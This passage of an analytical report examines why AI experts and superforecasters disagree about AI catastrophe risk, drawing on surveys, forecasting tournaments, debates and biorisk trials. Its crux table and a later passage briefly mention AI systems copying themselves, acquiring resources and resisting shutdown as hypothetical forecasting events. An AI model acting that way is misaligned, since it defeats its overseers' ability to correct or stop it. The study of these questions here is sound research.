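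Recruitment is a more serious problem. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Safety researchers made up about 9% of respondents, and the paper's percentages and averages fit a group of seven or eight people. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated an average of 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

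Such a small group could produce almost the whole correlation. Suppose familiarity with the term is unrelated to concern among academics and engineers, and also among safety researchers. The two would still be correlated across the full sample, because safety researchers have more of both. The overall correlation would be the product of two others. The first, between being a safety researcher and thinking the risks overstated, is about −0.4, based on Field's averages. The second, between being a safety researcher and knowing the term, would be about 0.5 if safety researchers' familiarity were 1.8 standard deviations above everyone else's, which is plausible for people who work on the subject. The product would be about −0.2, close to the −0.23 that Field found.

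Familiarity may still be related to concern among ordinary machine learning researchers. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would be a much better test. Until someone does that, the survey is good evidence that AI safety researchers worry more than other AI researchers, which few people doubted, but weak evidence about anyone else.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, however, 55% of the machine learning researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due, to a large extent or almost entirely, to misunderstandings of AI research.

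But ignorance of the basic argument can't fully explain low estimates. Some respondents to the 2023 survey read a short summary of the alignment problem, based on the writing of the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Of these, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but most didn't think it more valuable to work on. Many researchers apparently accept that the problem exists but not that it is especially urgent.

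### Specialists in AI risk

People who specialise in AI risk have given some much higher estimates, but for a much less severe outcome. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. The experts came from 37 countries and from industry, academia, government and civil society, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

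The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if current practices continue. Their highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. The experts still put five risks above 10%, and all 24 at 5% or more, if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions.

The AI experts in the XPT put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, about a sixtieth of the Delphi panel's highest figure. Most of that difference probably comes from how the two studies defined catastrophe. The XPT required more than 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study required more than a million. The Delphi study also counted financial losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable harm to things like democracy and privacy, even if nobody died, so a wave of AI-assisted fraud could qualify.

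The study also reports means rather than medians, so a minority of very high answers may have raised its figures.

Saeri and colleagues say that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below 10%. They also warn against combining the risks, because the categories overlap and one disaster might count under several. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely within five years. The study didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, so there is no reason to attribute that figure to the panel.

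Experts in the study rated severity only for the risks they specialised in, but everyone on the panel chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came near the top of both lists. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the whole panel's concerns, but only 20th when specialists rated severity. The two questions differ, so the rankings needn't match exactly, but specialists evidently don't always consider their own subject more alarming than outsiders do.

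### Experts on other dangers

The XPT's experts could provide another test, because most of them specialised in fields other than AI. If knowledge of AI raises estimates of AI catastrophe, the AI experts should give higher estimates than the others.

Comparing medians would be a poor test because the other experts are a mixed group. Researchers who study existential risk in general may know the arguments about AI safety better than some machine learning specialists. A difference between the groups might also reflect general pessimism, since participants who gave higher estimates for one risk tended to give higher estimates for others.

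A better test would compare each expert's estimate for AI with the same person's estimates for other dangers. Suppose a biosecurity specialist gives 4% for a catastrophic engineered pandemic and 4% for AI catastrophe, while an AI expert gives 4% for the pandemic and 12% for AI. They agree about pandemics, so the AI expert's higher figure for AI isn't just general pessimism. It might still be higher because specialists tend to see their own field as the most dangerous. To check for that, researchers would need to see whether biosecurity specialists also give higher estimates for pandemics than AI experts do.

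Even researchers can confuse which group gave an estimate. Saeri and colleagues say the XPT's forecasters estimated roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, but that was the AI experts' median, not the superforecasters'.

### Building AI and knowing the arguments

The surveys contain little evidence that people who know more about building AI systems give higher estimates. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, university and industry researchers each gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Researchers' years in the field and number of citations had no significant effect on when they expected machines to surpass humans at every task, though that question is about timing rather than danger. In Field's survey, the most concerned people were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts than the others, but the few safety researchers in his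 sample could also explain that difference.

Knowing how to build AI and knowing the safety arguments could plausibly affect estimates differently. Someone who trains models every day sees them fail in mundane ways and may find it hard to imagine one taking control. Safety arguments are mostly about systems far more capable than today's, and experience with current models is only indirect evidence about those. Field draws a similar contrast between people who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as an agent that might escape control.

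But selection could produce the same pattern even if neither kind of knowledge changed anyone's mind. People who find the safety arguments silly will probably stop reading before they learn what coherent extrapolated volition means. And people who think advanced AI is likely to kill everyone may decide against a career building it, which would leave machine learning with people who are less worried.

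## Does giving forecasters more information change their estimates?

Arguments have changed skilled forecasters' estimates very little. In the most thorough attempt, a group made up mostly of superforecasters spent eight weeks reading and debating the case for worrying about AI, and its median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Events seem to change forecasters' estimates more, sometimes lowering them. In the main studies, the same people gave estimates twice, but most of the studies were small and only one had a comparison group.

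### What a forecaster can expect to learn

A forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with each other can't expect new information to raise her estimate. If she knew that next month's reading would convince her the risk is 10%, she would already have reason to say 10% today. She may well expect her estimate to change, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by how likely they are, must cancel out.

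Suppose *U* is an AI-caused catastrophe and *C* is some earlier event that might change her mind. Then

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* if *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* if not *C*).

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give an example. A worried forecaster puts the risk at 25% and thinks *C* has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%:

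0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%.

She will probably end up more worried, because *C* probably won't happen. But her average later estimate is 25%, because her estimate would fall four times as much if *C* happened as it would rise if *C* didn't. *C* is a crux, a question whose answer will come earlier and would change a person's estimate of the later risk.

People with very low estimates can't expect to move far. Someone at 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to her estimate later reaching 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. For reaching 20%, the limit is 0.5%. Someone at 20% has far more room to move. She could coherently give an 80% chance to ending up near zero, as long as she gives the other 20% to becoming almost certain of disaster. So if sceptics hardly move during a debate, that is roughly what they should have expected, whatever the quality of the arguments.

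However, the rule applies only to what forecasters expect of their own estimates. A safety researcher who thinks a superforecaster has missed something can coherently expect her estimate to rise once she reads a certain paper. And when an advance in AI surprises everyone, many people may revise their estimates in the same direction. If that happened repeatedly, it would suggest that they had been too slow to account for something predictable.

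### Debate in the 2022 tournament

Superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates barely converged over months of debate in the XPT. The experts' final median probability of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought this was because many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction. He suspected this might be true even of some "AI experts", if they worked on something like robot arms. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was probably not enough for even a smart person to absorb the topic.

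Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Alexander quotes, gives some support for this. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human-level to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it a mystery how an AI could understand causality. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of causation, and the problem began to look solvable. But McCluskey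 thought the person probably had other doubts that they never discussed.

McCluskey saw only a small part of the tournament, and he was one of its more worried superforecasters. Still, if his experience was typical, the XPT provides little evidence on whether information changes estimates, because participants didn't receive much information.

Before reading the results, Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He lowered it to between 20% and 25% because so many experts and superforecasters disagreed with him, though he found the sceptics' arguments unimpressive. He is only one person, but his estimate changed more after he learned what others believed than most participants' estimates seem to have changed after they heard others' arguments.

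### Eight weeks on one question

When Alexander wrote this, the Forecasting Research Institute had already run a study that tests his explanation. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the XPT. In the tournament, all had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and they had stood out for explaining their forecasts well in writing and working well with others. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew a lot about AI, several of whom also had strong public forecasting records. The institute chose the concerned group partly on recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which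 funded the project.

The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, on why this may be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. Between calls they argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

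The forecasters estimated how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In the study, this meant either human extinction or a collapse that begins by 2100 and lasts at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
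| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typo. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell, so there is little evidence that 80 hours of study made them more worried.

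In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. But three of the six attributed the change to the world's response to AI, not to anything they had heard from a sceptic. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than these participants had expected. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because they now thought the world was more likely to slow or stop research on making AI more capable. Only one person cited something that sounds like a lesson from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, and the last gave no reason.

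This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that superforecasters give low estimates only because nobody has explained the problem to them. It also fits what happened when Samotsvety's members and Good Judgment's superforecasters read Carlsmith's report and still reached very different estimates. But arguments might still persuade other skilled forecasters, especially those who had never thought about AI. The institute deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already kept their low estimates through one tournament. The study also had no control group, so we can't tell what the sceptics would have estimated in May 2023 if they had spent those eight weeks on something else.

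The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Its subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration", a slightly more pessimistic phrase than the original report's "potential and pitfalls".

### Did the two sides understand each other?

The institute considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement: poor engagement or understanding, different expectations up to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and differences in outlook that go beyond AI.

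The two groups seem to have understood each other's arguments. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of its opponents mostly matched what the opponents wrote. Both groups said the sceptics emphasised how many things would have to go wrong, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how little of the argument for danger rests on observation. Both said the worried side pointed to fast progress, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to cut corners. One sceptic, writing in the voice of the worried side, complained about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

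A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' version of the worried case left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival would require many things to go right. This could matter because the sceptics' main argument was that extinction would require many unlikely steps, which makes the risk seem small. The same future can often be described instead as one where survival requires many successes, which makes the risk seem large. However, the report quotes only one concerned participant making the survival argument, so perhaps few people on either side gave it much thought.

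Being able to repeat an argument is also a low standard for understanding it. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach, and some participants complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

### The search for a crux

If the two groups disagreed only about what AI would do in the next few years, then agreeing on those events should bring their estimates together. The participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of them, and about an hour on each of four questions that were worded more carefully. They estimated how likely each event was and what their estimate of the long-run risk would be if it happened. The researchers used the rule above to calculate what each person's estimate should be if it didn't.

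The table shows some of the median answers. The medians for different questions come from different people, so the rows don't fit the rule exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
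| Respected alignment researchers change their views on the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters as a group change their views on the risk | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find dangerous abilities of the kind in the first row. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. The effect is small because the median sceptic would raise her estimate tenfold if evaluators found these abilities, but only to 1%, and the median concerned participant would lower hers by only a couple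 of points if they didn't.

The same question shows why each side might expect the other to move towards its view. A concerned participant who thinks the finding has a 25% chance should expect the typical sceptic's estimate to average 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.10% = 0.325% by 2030, more than three times its starting value. The sceptics, who gave the finding a 1% chance, had no reason to expect such a rise.

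Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person's estimate on either side did not depend on whether AI would speed up US economic growth, whether companies would be required to test models before deployment, or whether AI would write academic articles and popular apps by itself.

For sceptics, the most informative question was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. For the concerned group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether respected alignment researchers would change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a change of mind among people one trusts suggests they have learned something important. Relying on this is sensible for an individual, but if every superforecaster waits for the others to change their minds, none of them will.

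People may also imagine the same event differently. Asked to suppose that an AI resists shutdown, a worried person might picture one defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless program that only technically meets the description. Each then updates in a way that fits their existing beliefs.

Even the direction of an update could differ between the quick and more careful versions of a question. One question was about two disasters in which AI causes large and growing numbers of deaths. In the quick version, the concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe would rise to 37% if the disasters happened. In the more careful version, it would be lower if they happened (17%) than if they didn't (about 23%). The rewording may account for some of this. But such disasters are both a sign that AI is dangerous and a strong incentive to control it, so thinking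 for longer could easily reverse a forecaster's conclusion.

These results concern single questions. Nobody asked participants how their estimates would change if five surprising things all happened, and a sceptic who would barely respond to any one of them might respond more to all five together. So even though no single crux closes much of the gap, the next few years could still close a good deal of it.

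### A thousand years of risk

The groups were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, for at least one of three bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years: human extinction, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, or a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

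The two groups agree less than they may seem to, because a person could reach 30% mainly by expecting miserable lives and another could reach 40% mainly by expecting extinction. Still, the sceptics didn't regard advanced AI as safe, and mostly thought the danger was further off. The median date by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

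Spreading the risk out in this way greatly lowers any forecast for 2100. If a 30% risk is spread over a thousand years, with the same risk each year, the chance of a bad outcome before 2100 is only about 2.7%. The sceptics' forecast of 0.12% is much lower still, but it covers only existential catastrophe, which is a much narrower outcome.

The delay is puzzling, because both groups expected powerful AI this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics apparently expected centuries to pass between AI reaching that level and AI running the world. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that many tasks would still require humans. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the long gap the sceptics expected needs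 more research.

Different definitions of catastrophe don't explain the disagreement about this century either. When both groups estimated the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. So the sceptics' estimates weren't low only because they expected a few people to survive in remote places.

Rosenberg and colleagues also trace part of the disagreement to general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species reached their continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, which the sceptics thought a poor way to predict the future.

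Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what to make of this. One suggested that worried people have to rely on theory because they are predicting a break with the past, while sceptics can point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that one which fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not an exception. The sceptics' response is some evidence against the arguments, but it is weaker evidence than a rejection by people new to the subject would be, because the sceptics had already heard much of the case in the XPT and rejected it.

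### Nine months of events

Some sceptics in the debate said that theory hadn't persuaded them, but that they would take notice if real systems showed dangerous behaviour.

The best recent evidence on how forecasters respond to events comes from LEAP, because it asked the same people the same question in its first wave, in summer 2025, and again in its eighth, in April and May 2026. The question was how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average expected level for people who answered both times.

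| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups shrank by roughly half, from 0.36 to 0.17. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the likeliest level, but by 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century". Even so, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level.

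However, this scale measures the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad. Electricity and agriculture transformed the world without threatening human survival, and a forecaster who moves AI from level 7 to level 8 may expect it to cure diseases. The superforecasters were more likely than the experts to expect AI's effect on the US to be good. Their shift toward the experts' view shows that skilled forecasters do change their minds about AI, but not that they now think AI is more likely to kill people.

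Metaculus provides some less reliable evidence about estimates of danger. Astral Codex Ten reported in July 2023 that the site's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% in about a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Some of the rise may have come from new forecasters joining the site. The estimate itself is also uncertain, because another calculation from Metaculus questions at around the same time gave about 4%.

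### Biological risk

Two studies of AI and biological weapons show more clearly how forecasters respond to particular findings. They concern a human-caused epidemic that kills around 100,000 people. This is far below the threshold for an AI catastrophe, but it is much easier to connect to tests of current AI systems.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%. The experts' median estimate rose to 1.5% for a scenario in which large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

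These two figures suggest that a typical expert would have been surprised to see the new abilities soon. If the 0.3% forecast took every possibility into account, the experts can't have given the abilities more than a 20% chance, since 20% × 1.5% is already 0.3%. If they put the risk without the abilities at 0.2%, they gave the abilities only about an 8% chance. This is a rough calculation from medians, and some experts may have meant the 0.3% as the risk with existing technology.

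One of these capabilities seems to have emerged almost immediately. In April 2025, researchers published results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory work that they had written with 57 virologists. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that several leading models did better than most human experts. An article carried by Wish Pittsburgh concluded that AI could now do what forecasters had said would raise the risk fivefold.

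That goes slightly too far, because the 1.5% estimate assumed several abilities, not just this one, and beating most virologists is not quite the same as matching the best team. A forecaster who says she would raise her estimate also may not do so, since she may later decide that the test was easier than she had supposed. The article said that the institute planned to question the same experts again to find out, but no results from such a survey have been found.

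*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later study by Parry, Williams and colleagues, did record what happened when results came in, and this time the results were reassuring. It describes a trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. One randomly assigned group could use only the internet, and the other could also use LLMs from mid-2025. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

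| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters had expected LLMs to more than double the novices' success rate, but the LLMs made no detectable difference. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That change is small given how far the results were from the forecasts, but novices with chatbots are only one possible source of an outbreak, and the question also covered laboratory accidents.

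The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together, though this may not be entirely because of the trial, since they had also seen one another's predictions by then. This is still more agreement than the adversarial collaboration produced in eight weeks, perhaps because a trial gives everyone the same number to explain. There is no comparable trial of the claim that a highly capable AI would try to take control.

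The virology test and the trial suggest that whether more information raises estimates depends on what the information is. Someone who learned only about the test had reason to become more worried, but the trial alone was a reason to become less worried, even though both involved the same generation of models.

### Randomised readings and a public talk

Choosing at random who hears an argument is the cleanest way to measure its effect. No known study has done this with skilled forecasters. The nearest thing is part of Field's survey of people trained in machine learning, in which software randomly assigned each person one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about dangerous technology: Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that discusses technologies other than AI at length, and a vivid near-future scenario by the former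 OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article on the misuse of AI, used as a baseline because it didn't mention extinction.

Participants rated their agreement with the same nine statements before and after reading. They became very slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Readers liked Russell's passage best, but it didn't change their views noticeably more than the others did.

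Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each passage, so the study could reliably detect a difference between two passages only if it was larger than about 0.8 standard deviations. Few five-minute readings could have that much effect on people who already work in the field. Participants also answered by choosing a level of agreement, so someone whose estimate rose from 1% to 3% might have ticked the same box both times.

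A talk had a clearer effect on a very different audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers a Harvard event of about an hour at which Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. The moderator, Greg Kestin, put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered before and after the event, the median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The average rose by six percentage points, and people new to the subject changed their estimates most.

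| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave estimates similar to everyone else's. Afterwards, they tended to give lower estimates than people who were new to the arguments. Only two "experts" became less worried, but the overall pattern makes sense because the experts had already heard the arguments.

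It is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the arguments themselves, because there was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares, who co-wrote the paper with Kestin. The survey ended with the event, so it did not measure whether the effect lasted even a week. Someone who goes to hear a committed advocate should also expect a strong case. By the rule for coherent forecasters, she should raise her estimate only if the case is stronger than she expected, and lower it if the case is weaker. Since 60% of newcomers raised their estimates and none lowered them, either Soares made a stronger case than nearly all of them expected or they had not allowed for hearing a strong one.

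Superforecasters might be better at making that allowance, and a fairly small experiment could test this. Half the participants would be given the case for worry and the other half something unrelated. Assuming, as before, that one standard deviation in people's estimates is a factor of ten and that their answers before and after correlate at 0.9, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the typical estimate would require about 66 people, slightly more than the 60 superforecasters LEAP already has.

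## What besides knowledge or skill could explain the gap?

No single explanation fits all the evidence. The XPT's specialists gave higher estimates than its superforecasters of the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons and disease, as well as from AI, so knowledge of AI can't be the only cause of the gap. Part of the gap probably comes from who signed up as an expert, and part from a broader disagreement about how vulnerable the world is to catastrophe.

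### Who signed up as an expert

People who already think AI might kill everyone are more likely to study the danger and to volunteer for a four-month tournament about it. If this selection produced the gap, experts without ties to communities that worry about AI should give much lower estimates, and the gap should shrink in studies that recruit more widely.

The way the XPT recruited its experts gives some grounds for suspicion. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a call for participants on an online forum for effective altruists, asked applicants to first answer questions about their views on existential risk. According to the full report on the tournament, about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and 44% of experts but only 11% of superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly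 on causes related to existential risk. Williams expects the tournament's biorisk experts to be more worried than attendees of a typical global health security conference.

The 42% covers all the experts, so the share among AI specialists could be higher or lower. To estimate roughly how much these ties could explain, suppose people who have been to a meetup typically estimate 20%, people who haven't estimate 1%, and the two groups are otherwise alike. The shares differ by 33 percentage points, so the experts' typical estimate (the geometric mean) would be 20^0.33, or about 2.7 times, the superforecasters'. The actual ratio for AI catastrophe is 5.6. If 60% of the AI specialists had been to a meetup, ties could account for a factor of 4.6. But a twentyfold difference is a generous assumption. Among Samotsvety's forecasters, the highly engaged effective altruists gave estimates only about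 three times as high as the others. With the original 33-point gap, a threefold difference would account for a factor of 1.4.

Someone may go to meetups because she is already worried, or become worried because of the arguments she hears there. Neither the attendance figures nor the hours spent on existential risk can distinguish between these explanations.

Evidence from a survey that recruited more widely counts against selection as the main explanation. The 2023 AI Impacts survey chose machine learning researchers by where they had published, and their median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%. The XPT's AI experts gave 3% for extinction. The survey's wording covers more outcomes, but the comparison gives no sign that the XPT's experts were unusually alarmed. In an interview, Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, calls the experts a convenience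 sample, but is less concerned about selection because their estimates resemble those in earlier expert surveys (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

Selection may also have taken worried people out of the superforecaster group. A forecaster who becomes alarmed about AI may stop predicting elections and go to work on AI safety. Some people do both, since several of the worried participants in the institute's 2023 debate study had strong public forecasting records. But many would have had to leave for this to explain much of the gap. Raising the median of the XPT's 88 superforecasters to their present 75th percentile would take another 44 superforecasters, all with estimates above that level.

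Karger mentions two groups whose absence would make the measured gap too small. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and they would rather do something more enjoyable. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three refusals are weak evidence, but the superforecasters who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

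Personality could matter too. Spending months on a forecasting tournament is an odd thing for a researcher to do, though it is a familiar hobby for superforecasters. The experts who agreed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The organisers could test this by inviting academics from unrelated fields to a similar tournament. If those who accepted also gave high estimates, willingness to join would explain the high estimates better than knowledge of AI.

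### The gap on other risks

The tournament's other questions are a better test, because nuclear specialists have no special knowledge of AI. The table combines medians from Hadshar, from Williams, and from Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris. The specialists in each row are experts on that risk, except in the last row, which covers all the experts.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
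|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Pathogens, natural or engineered | 1.01% | 0.012% | 84 |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 1 |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

Specialists and superforecasters disagreed about nuclear war almost as much as they did about AI. If knowledge of AI were the whole explanation, they should have roughly agreed about nuclear war. The gap for pathogens is far larger but the least reliable, because only seven biorisk experts answered the question, in a survey after the tournament. The organisers had kept it out of the debates in case participants came up with dangerous ideas.

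The gap between experts and superforecasters on AI stands out more for the less extreme outcomes. The experts' estimate for AI catastrophe is 5.6 times the superforecasters'. For a catastrophe from any cause, the experts gave 20% and the superforecasters 9%, a ratio of 2.2. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) gives the tournament's medians for pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. For engineered pathogens, the experts gave 10.25% and the superforecasters 4%, a ratio of 2.6. For natural pathogens, they gave 8.14% and 3.62%, a ratio of 2.2.

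So specialists and superforecasters seem to differ by a factor of about 2.4 on questions about mass death in general. Dividing the 5.6-fold gap on AI catastrophe by 2.4 leaves a factor of about 2.3 that is specific to AI. By this rough estimate, about half of the gap (measured in ratios) would appear on any large risk, and the other half needs an explanation that involves AI. The comparison is loose because the pandemic questions use a lower threshold and "any cause" includes AI.

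The gap on pathogens also widens as the outcome gets worse, from about twofold for a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity to 84-fold for extinction. Clancy converted the forecasts into yearly risks from new biotechnology and estimates that the experts' figures imply a risk of death 20 times as high as the superforecasters' figures do, and a risk of extinction 140 times as high. When Good Judgment's superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report, they were also more sceptical of the worst outcome than of a costly failure.

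Biorisk experts and superforecasters mostly agreed about the risk from particular routes to a biological disaster, such as laboratory leaks and attacks by states or terrorists, but they disagreed about the total risk. Williams suggests two possible reasons. One or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route. Or the experts may have had in mind a route that the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If that route involved AI, worry about AI would have raised their estimates of biological risk.

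Nuclear risk is a good subject for a further test. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute was surveying about 100 nuclear experts. It chose a survey over another long tournament because so many XPT experts had dropped out. If there were a large gap between these experts and superforecasters, knowledge of AI couldn't explain it, and the survey format would make it harder to attribute the gap to the unusual kind of person who joins a four-month debate.

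### Are the worried participants just pessimists?

In the XPT, people who gave high estimates of catastrophe from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease. The simplest explanation is that some people are more pessimistic in general.

In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggests another explanation, that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is. Someone who thinks governments handle crises badly has a good reason to worry about several dangers at once. He says it is impossible to tell this apart from some people being far too optimistic and others far too pessimistic. AI itself could also link the risks. A participant who expects AI to help people make biological weapons, or to destabilise relations between nuclear powers, should raise her estimates of all three risks, whatever her temperament.

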